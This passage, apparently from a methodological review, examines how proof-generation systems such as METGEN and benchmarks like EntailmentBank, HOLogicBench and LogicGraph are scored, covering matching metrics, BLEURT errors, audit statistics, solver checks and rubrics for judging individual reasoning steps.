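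- s1: A full moon comes after a waxing gibbous moon
- s2: A full moon is a phase of the moon
- s3: A waxing gibbous is a phase of the moon

The expert joins all three at once:

```
s1 & s2 & s3 -> hypot
```

Their system, METGEN, joins two of them and then adds the third:

```
s2 & s3 -> p1: Full moons and waxing gibbous moons are both phases;
s1 & p1 -> hypot
```

Both trees are valid. Their leaves are identical, so leaf F1 is 100%. But neither of METGEN's steps has the same premises as the expert's single step, so step F1 and the overall score are both 0.

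METGEN joins only two statements at a time, but 26% of the gold trees in the test set contain a step with three or more premises. Its overall score on those trees is therefore 0, regardless of how well it reasons.

The number of equally good groupings grows quickly with the length of the proof. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) gives the example of a logic problem with one fact, *a*, and five rules: *a* implies *b*, *b* implies *c*, and so on up to *f*. A solver that applies one rule at a time has only one way to prove *f*. If it can also merge neighbouring rules, turning "*a* implies *b*" and "*b* implies *c*" into "*a* implies *c*", there are 42 minimal proofs. All 42 use every premise and take five steps, but no step appears in all of them.

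How much this matters depends on the dataset. Juran and colleagues counted the steps that every proof of a problem must contain under a stated set of rules. In ProofWriter's deepest problems, these make up 94% of the steps in the smallest proof, so a model that departs from the reference has usually made a mistake. In FLD×2, another synthetic logic dataset, problems labelled as five steps deep have only about two such steps on average. EntailmentBank's everyday inferences don't come from a fixed list of rules, so these steps can't be counted the same way. *HOLogicBench* (2026) avoids relying on one reference by storing several minimal proofs for each answer.

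### Leaf scores that come almost free

*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) points out that regrouping affects leaf scores less, because different valid trees often have the same leaves. That makes leaf F1 look like the safer measure. But in the no-distractor condition, a model earns full marks just by using everything it is given. For the spoon question, this is enough:

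```
s1 & s2 & s3 & s4 -> hypot
```

When a model is given only the facts a proof needs, a tree that links them all directly to the hypothesis has a leaf F1 of 100%, even though it leaves out every intermediate conclusion. Its step F1 is 0. Dalvi and colleagues report a leaf F1 of 99.0% and a step F1 of 51.5% in this condition. METGEN's leaf F1 is 100% because it is instructed to continue until it has used every fact.

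The same trick earns a perfect overall score whenever the expert's tree has only one step, as it does for 87 of the 340 test questions. A program that always joined all the supplied facts in one step, without reading any of them, would have an overall AllCorrect of 25.6%. The model that Dalvi and colleagues trained scored 35.3%. Anyone reporting results for this condition should include the 25.6% baseline or leave out the one-step trees.

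### The right facts joined by invalid steps

Even when distractors make the leaf score meaningful, a perfect leaf score does not show how the model combined the facts. Here is a simplified version of the dark-room case that Dalvi and colleagues reported, with an invented gold tree. The hypothesis is that the person outside cannot see the person in the room.

- s1: One person is in a dark room
- s2: Another person is looking in from outside
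- s3: Nobody can see things in a dark room

```
Expert:
s1 & s3 -> i1: Nobody can see the person in the room;
s2 & i1 -> hypot

Model:
s1 & s2 -> p1: The person outside can see the person in the room;
s3 & p1 -> hypot
```

Leaf F1 is 100%, step F1 is 0 and the overall score is 0. The valid moon tree has exactly the same three scores.

The intermediate score may not separate the two trees either. In the dark-room tree, p1 shares more leaves with the hypothesis than with i1, so the program compares p1 with the hypothesis. The two sentences are nearly identical, but one has "can" and the other has "cannot". If BLEURT accepts the pair, intermediate F1 is 0.67. The moon tree also gets 0.67 if BLEURT rejects its p1.

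Hong and colleagues found a worse case, in which a predicted tree combined a relevant fact with a distractor and drew a conclusion that did not follow. The alignment matched both that conclusion and the root to the gold hypothesis, and both passed the BLEURT check, so intermediate F1 was 1.0 while step F1 was 0. The scorer does not penalize a tree when two of its conclusions match the same gold one.

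They also found a bug in the official code that inflated the strict version of this score, intermediate AllCorrect. The code awarded it whenever precision was 1, even if the model missed some of the expert's conclusions. For the no-distractor condition, Hong and colleagues quote an originally published score of 52.9%, while the revised paper by Dalvi and colleagues gives 38.5%. Older papers may cite the higher figure.

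### Conclusions that look alike but mean different things

A model can also get every label right and still write a bad conclusion. Suppose it reproduces the structure of the volcano tree but adds a "not":

```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions do not block sunlight;
sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

Leaf F1 and step F1 are both 100%, though neither step is valid. The overall score is 0 if BLEURT detects the "not" and perfect otherwise.

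BLEURT's specificity is 0.80, so it will mark some wrong conclusions as correct, and measures like this are known to handle negation poorly. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) gives an example in which BLEURT-20 scores a sentence at 0.67 against a reference that means the opposite. BLEURT-20 is not the version EntailmentBank uses, so the 0.67 can't be compared with the 0.28 threshold.

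Anschütz and colleagues also report results from a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations. Replacing a translation with an unrelated sentence had an effect of 0.81 on BLEURT-20. Negating the translation had an effect of only 0.15, about the same as deleting a noun (0.14), and replacing a word with its opposite had an effect of 0.09. Negations and opposites matter most in a proof because they can turn a valid step into an invalid one.

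A weaker conclusion is harder to spot than an opposite one. If the model writes "Eruptions may block a little sunlight", the facts support the first step more easily, but the second step becomes worse because a little lost sunlight won't kill plants. Conclusions can also be too specific. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* describes a question whose hypothesis is that the next new moon will be on June 30. The model from Dalvi and colleagues concluded from two general facts about the phases of the moon that the next new moon would come 28 days after June 2, though neither fact mentions a date. The valid conclusion, that it would come 28 days after the last new moon, is worded almost the same way.

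This error can have added at most about 5 percentage points to the 2021 model's overall score of 25.6% in the distractor condition. The published percentages imply that only 25 of its trees had more than one step and matched the expert's structure completely, and 18 of those passed BLEURT. If a model matched the structure of more multistep trees, its score would depend on BLEURT far more often.

BLEURT also makes the opposite mistake. Its sensitivity is 0.88, so some valid trees that match the expert's structure fail on wording alone.

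### Overall scores that fall as trees grow

Here the expert's tree is a chain of four steps. The model copies it exactly, except that it uses s6 instead of s2 at the start:

```
s1 & s6 -> p1;
p1 & s3 -> p2;
p2 & s4 -> p3;
p3 & s5 -> hypot
```

Leaf F1 is 80%, step F1 is 75%, and the overall score is 0. A longer tree has more chances for a single difference like this. A model that matched each step 90% of the time, independently, would match every step in 90% of one-step trees, 73% of three-step trees and 35% of ten-step trees, even though it would be no worse at individual inferences in the longer trees.

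Dalvi and colleagues break down their results in the distractor condition by the number of steps in the gold tree:

| Steps in gold tree | Questions | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Overall AllCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 97.0% | 82.2% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 90.5% | 35.0% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 52 | 87.5% | 25.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 38 | 87.9% | 33.2% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 28 | 87.3% | 27.9% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 51 | 76.5% | 11.9% | 0% |

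Compounding alone can't explain the fall from one step to two. Two independent steps that each matched 79% of the time would both match 63% of the time, but the model's two-step trees matched only 18% of the time. In a one-step tree, the model only has to choose the leaves. With two steps, it also has to group them as the expert did and write a conclusion that passes the BLEURT check.

As a result, the average is mostly a score for one-step inference. The percentages correspond to 87 complete matches out of 340. Of those 87, 69 were one-step trees, 15 had two steps and 3 had four. A different mix of lengths would change the score even if the model stayed the same. If the six groups in the table counted equally, the overall score would fall from 25.6% to about 17.5%.

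IRGR, a later system, had the same problem. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022) reports that IRGR never fully matched a gold tree with more than four steps in any of the three conditions.

### What readers found in the unmatched trees

Dalvi and colleagues read 50 imperfect trees from their development set and sorted them by type of error. The IRGR paper reports a similar check of 50 imperfect trees from the distractor condition.

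| Cause | EntailmentBank's 2021 model | IRGR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing leaves | About 50% | 52% |
| Valid tree that did not match | About 25% | 12% |
| Invalid steps | About 20%, all with the right leaves | 32%, including skipped steps |
| Disconnected or malformed tree | About 5% | 4% |
| Right steps, wrong conclusion | Under 5% | Not a separate category |

In both checks, the most common problem was a real mistake about evidence. For a question about why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, the 2021 model left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood. Without that fact, the tree couldn't explain why finding an animal would help a mosquito find food. The estimated share of unmatched trees that were valid was 25% in one check and 12% in the other. Each sample had only 50 trees, so the difference could be due to chance.

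Dalvi and colleagues also checked 100 individual steps from imperfect trees. They judged 30% correct and another 13% nearly correct, so trees with an overall score of 0 still contained a fair amount of good reasoning. Even in 12% of the steps they classed as failures, the conclusion followed from its premises but differed from the expert's or did not help to prove the hypothesis.

In a third check, people rated 50 randomly chosen trees from the no-distractor condition, whether or not the trees matched the expert ones. They judged 58% fully correct. Matching counted about 35% as fully correct across the whole test set, so the paper concludes that matching underestimates the model by about 20 percentage points. But the paper doesn't give the match rate for the 50 trees that people read. If that sample contained more matches than usual, some of the gap is due to chance.

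Hong and colleagues provide better evidence because they give both figures for the same trees. Three students judged the trees that each of three systems produced for 100 test questions, and they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76 for whole trees. The three systems were METGEN, a smaller version of the 2021 model, and a variant of that model that builds its tree one step at a time. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every match is valid.

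| System and condition | Matched gold tree | Judged valid | Valid share of non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 model, no distractors | 35% | 46% | 17% |
| Stepwise variant, no distractors | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| METGEN, no distractors | 36% | 53% | 27% |
| 2021 model, distractors | 21% | 26% | 6% |
| Stepwise variant, distractors | 25% | 35% | 13% |
| METGEN, distractors | 27% | 39% | 16% |

Matching understated every system's validity, but by different amounts. Without distractors, METGEN led the 2021 model by 1 point on matching and by 7 points on validity. Part of this difference is probably because METGEN is restricted to two-premise steps, so it produces valid trees that cannot match the annotated ones. The students also judged 100 single steps from each system in the distractor condition and found 70% of METGEN's steps valid, compared with 38% of the 2021 model's.

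The valid share of non-matches can be much higher. *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (2023) describes a hand check of 100 trees that had passed an automatic validity test. Of these, 61 matched the gold tree, 30 were different but valid, and 9 were invalid, so about 77% of the 39 non-matches were valid.

That sample was filtered, so it is weak evidence about the system's ordinary output. But the same thing should happen as models improve. Better models produce fewer invalid trees, but their valid trees can still differ from the expert's for the same reasons as before. A model that never made an invalid inference could still score well below 100%, only because of differences in style. Matching is therefore likely to understate the validity of the best models' reasoning the most.

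### Correcting a score by audit

An evaluator can estimate the true share of valid trees by reading a sample of the matches and a sample of the non-matches. If *m* is the match rate, *a* the share of matches that are valid and *b* the share of non-matches that are valid, the share of all trees that are valid is:

$$V = m\,a + (1 - m)\,b$$

With a match rate of 35.3%, every match valid and 35% of the rest valid, this gives:

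$$V = 0.353 \times 1 + 0.647 \times 0.35 = 0.579$$

That matches the 58% from the human ratings because 35% is the value of *b* those ratings imply. If *b* were 25%, as in the sample of 50 imperfect trees, the result would be 51%.

The evaluator shouldn't assume that every match is valid (*a* = 1), because the gold tree may contain a bad step or BLEURT may have accepted a wrong conclusion. If only 95% of matches were valid, the estimate would fall from 58% to 56%.

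Most of the reading should still go to the non-matches. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the general method for estimating accuracy from separate random samples of different groups. To get the most precise estimate from a fixed amount of reading, the evaluator gives more of it to groups that are large and whose members vary most. Here the non-matches are both the larger group and the more mixed one. If *n₁* is the number of matches read and *n₀* the number of non-matches, the standard error of the estimate is approximately:

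$$SE = \sqrt{m^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_1} + (1-m)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{n_0}}$$

Suppose someone reads 20 matches and 80 non-matches, and finds that 95% of the matches and 35% of the non-matches are valid. The estimated share of all trees that are valid is then 56%, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Reading 100 trees chosen at random from the whole set would give a margin of about 10 points. Either audit would take roughly 11 hours, at two minutes a step and about three steps a tree.

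The formula fails if all 20 checked matches are valid, because it then treats *a* as known exactly. Up to about 14% of all the matches could still be invalid, which would lower the final estimate by about 5 points.

Readers also need a rule for judging large steps. In the no-distractor condition, a model can go from all the supplied facts to the hypothesis in a single step. Those facts are the leaves of the expert's tree and are supposed to prove the hypothesis, so a lenient reader could call every such tree valid. The IRGR check counted skipped steps as faults, which may partly explain why it found fewer valid non-matches. A sensible rule is to reject any step that a reader can't follow without writing down an intermediate conclusion. Readers should apply it without knowing which model wrote the tree or whether the tree matched the expert's.

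### Sampling error and comparisons between models

A score from a limited number of questions also has sampling error, even if every tree is judged perfectly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a score of 0 or 1 on each of *n* questions, where *p* is the average score:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for the match rate of 35.3% on 340 trees extends about 5 points either way. For the human rating of 58% on 50 trees, it extends about 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%.

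This formula is unsuitable for small groups of questions. For long trees, with no matches in 51 questions, it gives a margin of zero, but a model with a true match rate of 7% would have about a 2.5% chance of the same result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula for fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends Bayesian intervals or more careful traditional methods. It also warns that the usual method doesn't apply to F-scores that are not simple averages. The method works for an F1 calculated for each tree and then averaged, provided the evaluator uses the actual spread of the scores instead of the formula for 0s and 1s. An F1 calculated by pooling all the steps needs a different method.

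The difference between two models' scores is affected by the uncertainty in both. If each model matches about 35% of 340 trees and the evaluator treats the results as unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so a 5-point lead would be inconclusive. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, since the same questions are usually hard for both. Suppose model A matches the gold tree on 30 questions where model B does not, and B matches it on 13 where A does not. A leads by 5 points, and the margin of error is now just under 4, so the difference is probably real.

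Running each model several times helps too, because a model may build a different tree each time. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that evaluators can detect much smaller differences when they combine repeated runs with question-by-question comparison.

None of this removes the bias from matching. In the no-distractor results from Hong and colleagues, about 76% of the 2021 model's valid trees matched the gold tree, compared with 68% of METGEN's. If two new models had those rates and each produced valid trees for half the questions, their matching scores would be 38% and 34%. A larger test set would only make that misleading 4-point gap look more certain.

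An audit of one model can't correct the score of another either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a correction is biased when its rates come from outputs with a different true accuracy. For example, without distractors, 17% of the 2021 model's non-matches were valid. Applying that rate to METGEN puts its valid trees at 47%, but the students judged 53% valid. With distractors, the same method gives 32% instead of 39%.

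Lee and colleagues prefer a correction based on how often the scoring method accepts valid outputs and rejects invalid ones. This correction remains unbiased when accuracy changes, as long as those two rates stay the same. The rates don't stay the same in tree matching, because a model's style affects how often its valid trees match. Using the 2021 model's 76% to correct METGEN's score also gives about 47%.

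Each model therefore needs its own audit, and the margin of error on the comparison has to include the error from both audits. Even METGEN's 7-point lead in the human ratings is uncertain. With 100 questions and no question-by-question results, its margin of error is about 14 points. The 13-point lead with distractors is only just larger than its margin of error. For a close comparison, the same readers should judge both models' trees for the same randomly chosen questions, and the evaluator should calculate the difference question by question.

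## Giving credit to valid proofs that differ from the expert's

Auditing a sample of trees corrects a model's average score, but it doesn't fix wrong marks on trees outside the sample. An evaluator can instead change the scoring so that it accepts more valid trees. The easiest change is to convert the model's tree and the expert's tree to a standard form before comparing them. Storing several gold proofs for each question takes more work. Checking the model's steps with a solver requires no gold proof, but someone has to translate the steps into logic.

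### Putting trees into a standard form

A program can *merge* two steps by deleting the intermediate conclusion between them and passing its premises to the step that used it. In METGEN's tree for the moon question, the first step combines s2 and s3 to show that full moons and waxing gibbous moons are both phases (p1), and the second combines p1 with s1 to reach the hypothesis. Deleting p1 leaves a single step from all three facts to the hypothesis, which matches the expert's tree. Step F1 correctly rises from 0 to 100%.

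A program could also split the expert's step. Hong and colleagues note that a step with three or more premises can usually become several valid steps with two premises each. But three premises can pair up in three ways, and someone has to write a new sentence for each pairing, whereas merging needs only the labels.

Sometimes neither tree is a more detailed version of the other, so the program has to merge steps in both. One simple rule is to keep a conclusion only if the other tree has a conclusion that rests on exactly the same leaves. In the volcano example, the expert's int1 rests on sent2 and sent5, while the other tree's int1 rests on sent4 and sent5. Neither has a counterpart, so the program deletes both, and each tree becomes the same single step from three leaves to the hypothesis.

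Unfortunately, the same rule gives full marks to the invalid dark-room tree, based on a case from Dalvi and colleagues. There the model combined s1 and s2 into the false conclusion that the person outside can see the person in the room (p1), then added s3, while the expert combined s1 and s3 first. After merging, both trees become:

```
s1 & s2 & s3 -> hypot
```

Step F1 and the overall score both rise from 0 to 100%, because the hypothesis is now the only conclusion to compare. Merging has deleted the false conclusion that showed the tree was invalid, and the scorer still doesn't distinguish this tree from the valid moon tree.

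This happens whenever two trees have the same leaves and use each leaf once. In the worst case, all the steps merge into one that goes from the leaves to the hypothesis, and the step score adds no information to the leaf score.

A more cautious program merges steps only in the model's tree. The moon tree still gets credit and the dark-room tree goes back to 0, but the valid volcano tree also goes back to 0. Merging can still hide errors. If METGEN had written that full moons and waxing gibbous moons are the same phase, the program would have deleted that sentence and given the tree full marks.

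In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in checking mathematical proofs. Suppose a proof derives *b* from *a*, and then *c* from *b*. Showing that *c* follows from *a* doesn't show that either step is correct, because a strong prover can reach *c* directly without testing a faulty step. They therefore split proofs into smaller steps before checking them, and tell the model that does the splitting to preserve the original claims and calculations so that it doesn't repair errors in the proof.

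So merging is best used to decide which steps people check. If a model's tree matches the expert's after merging, a reader needs to check only the original steps that the program merged, which in the moon tree are two short steps.

A scorer can merge steps more safely when a parser has checked each one. Models can skip steps even in PrOntoQA's single-proof problems, so Saparov and He compared a strict proof score with looser ones. The strict score requires every step on the path to the conclusion to match the gold proof's step size. The models' answer accuracy tracked the scores that allowed skipped steps much better than the strict score. So step size can distort a score even when a problem has only one proof.

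### Storing several gold derivations

When a valid proof uses different facts from the expert's, merging can't help, and the answer key needs more than one proof. *HOLogicBench* uses a program to write these keys for 1,379 cases. Of these, 1,079 concern expense claims under a university's reimbursement policy, and 300 apply legal-style rules to a set of facts. Many cases require reasoning about the rules themselves, such as whether one policy overrides another. The theorem prover Isabelle confirms each answer.

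Suppose a university pays a travel claim if the trip was authorised and the traveller has either a receipt or a manager's waiver. A traveller has authorisation, a receipt and a waiver. One valid proof cites the authorisation and the receipt, and another cites the authorisation and the waiver. If the answer key contained only the first proof, a model that gave the second would lose marks for a valid argument.

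Listing every possible proof would create the opposite problem. A proof can cite both documents when one is enough, or include any number of unnecessary intermediate steps, and a padded answer would then match something in the key. *HOLogicBench* therefore stores only *minimal sufficient derivations*, which it finds as follows:

1. Start from the confirmed answer and list every way the rules allow of justifying it directly.
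2. Do the same for each premise until every branch ends in the facts of the case. If "A and B" is true, the derivation must justify both parts. If "A or B" is true, justifying either part is enough.
3. Treat derivations that differ only in the order or repetition of their premises as the same.
4. Compare the complete derivations that use the same named rules. Discard one if another needs only some of its facts, or needs the same facts but has fewer nodes.

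The program never compares derivations that use different named rules, so a longer derivation that uses another rule stays in the key. It also waits until derivations are complete before discarding any, because an extra fact in a partial proof doesn't increase the total number of facts used if the rest of the proof needs it anyway.

The paper proves that this procedure finds every derivation that meets the definition and no others, provided that the encoded rules are faithful and contain no loops. The key can still omit valid proofs, because it contains only those at the level of detail that the encoded rules use.

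To score a model's reasoning, the main evaluation compares the text with every stored derivation and keeps the best result. If $m$ is a measure of similarity, $\tau$ the model's reasoning and $\mathfrak{G}$ the set of stored derivations, the score is:

$$m^{\star} = \max_{\mathcal{G} \in \mathfrak{G}} m(\tau, \mathcal{G})$$

A model doesn't lose marks for choosing one derivation over another, because only the best match counts. It also can't get credit for combining parts of several derivations, because each comparison uses a single complete one.

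Across 16 model configurations, final-answer accuracy averaged 53.9% and ranged from 45% to 66.0%, with GLM-5.3-Flash the highest. The similarity scores were far less informative, because the average on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. Even a large key doesn't help much if the measure can't distinguish a good argument from a bad one on the same subject.

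A second evaluation compared individual steps. GPT-6-Luna matched the steps in five models' answers to 500 cases with those in up to three stored derivations most similar to each answer. Precision is the share of the answer's steps that match the derivation, and coverage is the share of the derivation that the answer states correctly. *Critical steps* are those that appear in every stored derivation for a case. All figures are percentages.

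| Model | Correct answers | Precision | Coverage | F1 | Critical steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, thinking | 69.0 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.0 | 32.1 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 62.4 | 28.7 | 26.9 | 23.9 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 58.2 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.0 | 35.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 17.7 |

Much of the reasoning may have been valid despite these very low scores. The stored derivations average about 6,800 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 450 for the models' answers, so a model that omits routine checks will have low coverage even if it makes no mistakes. Precision also underestimates validity, because a valid step earns no credit if it isn't in the chosen derivation. Each case has an average of 192 stored derivations, so the three that the program selected may not include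 the best match.

The critical-step scores are harder to dismiss, since taking another stored route can't explain a missing critical step. But they still don't show whether the model got the step wrong or left it unstated. A separate error analysis is more useful. In it, GPT-6 Astra examined 80 outputs with correct answers, from a partly different group of models, and found reasoning errors in 12 (15%). That is a real problem, though much smaller than the table suggests. Storing several derivations makes it possible to credit different routes, but it doesn't solve the problem of proofs whose steps are larger or smaller than the expert's.

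### Checking the steps with a solver

A solver can avoid both problems because it doesn't need a gold proof. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 problems, each with 2 to 19 ways to prove its conclusion. In the opening example, the conclusion is that Emma can enter the vault. She can use a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort, and different premises support each route.

They define a *path* as a set of premises that proves the conclusion but no longer does if any one of them is removed. This definition concerns only the premises, so proofs that group the same premises differently, such as the moon trees, would count as one path.

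To make a problem, a program starts from the conclusion and works backwards. It picks a basic form of argument, creates the premises that the argument needs, and then creates premises for those. It adds a new path by returning to an intermediate conclusion and building a second argument for it. New premises get new symbols so that they don't create extra paths by accident. A language model then turns the symbols into a story, such as one about a research team studying wheat. Problems average about six steps in depth.

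The evaluator handles a model's answer in three stages:

1. A language model separates the answer into individual proofs, replaces phrases such as "from the previous step" with explicit references, and translates each step into logic.
2. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, tests whether each step follows from the premises it cites. It then tests whether the final conclusion follows from the supplied premises that the proof uses.
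3. A language model classifies any failures, for example as an invented fact or an insufficient premise.

Testing each step catches errors that merging hides. In the dark-room tree, p1 doesn't follow from s1 and s2, so a correct translation would fail at that step even though the three leaves together prove the hypothesis. Testing the whole proof catches a different error, in which every step is valid but the argument relies on a premise that the problem didn't supply.

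With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the translator, the evaluator agreed with human experts on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. Judge models agreed with the experts on at most 87% of steps, even though they had the reference proofs. The experts were four of the paper's authors, so an independent check would be welcome. Translation was also easy, because the problems began as formulas and the translator was given examples of how those formulas were turned into sentences.

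A prover also accepts valid steps of any size. This helps when a model combines two or three inferences that a reader could easily follow. But a model could also cite all the premises of a path and jump straight to the conclusion, and the prover would accept the step even though it shows no intermediate reasoning. An evaluator who wants to see that reasoning should limit the number of premises per step. A limit of three would still allow every form of argument used to build these problems.

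*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) used Lean, a proof checker, to check proofs from small fine-tuned models. All 52 valid proofs in the sample had the correct final label, but exact matching would have rejected eight of them (15%) because they differed from the gold version. The share could be much higher for models that haven't learned from the gold proofs.

A strict check can still favour proofs written in the expected style. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used a parser to extract simple assertions from models' reasoning and a prover to test them. The reasoning failed the test of whether it supported the answer in 10.6% of cases for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right, compared with 2.3% for a model trained on gold proofs. The paper treats 10.6% as an upper limit on the real failure rate, because the method can reject valid arguments that skip steps or work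 by elimination.

### Finding one proof and finding several

Wu and colleagues asked models from 2025 to give as many different proofs as they could. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Attempted proofs that were valid | Paths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.1 | 90.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.2 | 76.9 | 45.8 |
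| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 73.4 | 51.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7 | 47.8 | 15.7 |
| o3 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 | 6.0 |

The best model almost always found a proof but missed two-fifths of the paths. On one problem with four paths, o3 gave several solutions that all used the same path. Wu and colleagues conclude that models commit to one path too early.

That conclusion fits o3 better than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini found 70% of the paths on problems with two to four paths, and 48% on problems with eight or more. Since 48% of at least eight paths is nearly four or more, it found more proofs on the harder problems. It was also slightly more likely to find at least one proof on those problems (97%, up from 93%).

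An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model reasons validly should use the first two columns. One valid proof establishes a conclusion, so a model that stops there hasn't made a mistake. Asking for several proofs is still useful when one of them is too easy. *multiPRover* (2021), an early system that generated sets of proofs, gives an example in which the simplest proof just looks up the conclusion among the supplied facts, so only the longer proofs show whether the system can reason.

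The results also show that a single gold proof would work badly here. If a problem has eight valid paths and a model chooses one at random, its proof will match the gold proof one time in eight.

### Which method to use

A solver is the best choice when the problems come from formal logic. It works much worse on everyday language, because translation errors and unstated common knowledge make valid steps fail the check. Informal mathematics is also difficult. *StepProof* (2025) reports that many steps in its test set had no provable formal version, and recommends splitting proofs as finely as possible.

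Scoring against several gold derivations works well when the rules are written down and a program can search them for valid derivations. Nobody could write 192 derivations per case by hand. For school science, it is more realistic to build up the answer key from audits. Whenever readers accept a tree that doesn't match any in the key, the evaluator adds it and rescores every model. Readers should check the same number of trees from each model, or the key will favour the models whose trees they have read most.

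Merging works on any dataset with labelled premises, but people or a solver must still check the steps it removes.

Keeping a single reference can also be reasonable when the model can use only a closed list of premises and a convention fixes the size of each step, because a valid proof then has little room to differ. PrOntoQA meets both conditions, and ProofWriter comes close. Engineering calculations may be similar. *EngTrace* (2025) pairs each problem with one exact solution and uses a judge model only where matching can't decide. The strongest models it tested were hard to tell apart by their final answers, but they differed in how closely they followed the reference solution and how often they made arithmetic errors. Checking the numbers can still miss a misstated rule that happens to give the right result.

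The convention for dividing proofs into steps has to be specific. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) proposes starting a new step only when another inference uses the result, when the result needs its own justification, or when a listed operation requires it. For example, replacing any number of symbols at once counts as one step. The paper claims only that using the same rules makes two proofs comparable, not that these are the smallest possible steps.

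Even detailed rules may not produce consistent steps for ordinary text. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) gave two language models the same instructions for drawing reasoning graphs, including rules to put one operation in each step and to keep a lookup separate from the operation that uses it. The two models' graphs had the same number of steps in fewer than half of 6,550 cases.

EntailmentBank meets only one of the two conditions. Its easier tasks restrict the premises, but its guidelines let annotators combine two, three or more facts in a step. A person therefore still has to check trees that use the right leaves but don't match the expert's.

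## Judging each step directly

A person or a language model can also judge each step directly, without a gold tree or a translation into logic. The judge reads the premises and the conclusion and decides whether the conclusion follows. This works no matter how the model groups its facts. But sensible readers disagree about what follows from what, so the judge needs detailed rules, and the evaluator needs to know how often the judge is wrong.

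### Rules for scoring a step

Weir and colleagues wrote such rules for RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), a set of about 1,000 expert-labelled steps. They took three criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, and added redundancy. Annotators score each on a scale from 1 to 5:

- *Relevance* is how much difference a premise makes to the conclusion.
- *Acceptability* is whether readers should grant the premise. For the science questions, annotators score it as factual accuracy.
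- *Redundancy* is whether a premise adds anything to the others. Confusingly, 5 means that it is entirely new information.
- *Sufficiency* is whether the premises together give enough reason to believe the conclusion.

Sufficiency is a score for the whole step, and a step counts as valid if it gets 4 or 5. Annotators don't choose this score freely. The guidelines contain over 30 conditions, most of which cap it. Here are some of them in shortened form:

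| Condition | Highest sufficiency score |
|---|---|
| The premises contradict the conclusion | 1 |
| A premise restates the conclusion | 2 |
| The conclusion assumes an effect that is not directly linked to its cause | 2 |
| The step has two flaws, such as an irrelevant premise and a missing one | 2 |
| One premise is false, but the step would otherwise be perfect | 3 |
| The step omits something that a 10-year-old would not work out | 3 |
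| The step omits something that a 10-year-old would work out | 4 |

One question in RDTE is which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The hypothesis is that erosion does, and a language model proposed three premises:

| Premise | Factuality | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape | 5 | 5 | 5 |
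| The Grand Canyon is a landscape | 5 | 3 | 5 |

All three premises are true, but the step gets only 2 for sufficiency because nothing connects erosion with *widening*. Folding can also change a landscape, so the same argument would support that wrong answer. The condition about causes and effects is enough to cap the score at 2, but in their note the annotators instead blame missing information combined with a redundant premise. The verdict is easier to defend than the individual scores, because the annotators gave the third premise full marks for redundancy and marked it down for relevance.

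Two better premises would be "Erosion wears away the Grand Canyon's walls" and "A canyon becomes wider when its walls wear away". The step still wouldn't rule out the other answers, but under the guidelines, annotators should ignore the word "best" in questions like this.

The cap for false premises is a problem when measuring validity alone. BaRDa's argument about the magnetic penny is valid, but RDTE's science rules would give it at most 3. An evaluator should drop the cap and record separately whether the premises are true. RDTE's other questions come from HotpotQA, a collection that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. Weir and colleagues did not score factuality for these questions because they reasoned that readers can't be expected to know facts such as an actor's birth year.

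### How well experts agree

RDTE's annotators agreed on 79% of the steps before discussing their differences, and their Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.53. The best earlier dataset of this kind had 70% agreement and an alpha of 0.34. Its annotators had only general instructions for judging whether the reasoning went wrong.

The detailed rules probably explain much of the improvement, but the annotators may explain some of it. They were four of the paper's authors, and they worked out the conditions together. They still often disagreed. According to Weir and colleagues, the cause was usually an oversight, such as missing one of the conditions. The annotators settled these cases by discussion, which corrected mistakes that a single expert's labels would have kept.

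Only 27% of the steps, all written by GPT-4 or ChatGPT, counted as valid. At least one premise was irrelevant in 49% of the steps, and at least one was redundant in 36%. These were candidate steps from a search, and some supported wrong answers, so 27% isn't the rate to expect in finished proofs.

### Why precision mattered for RDTE's judges

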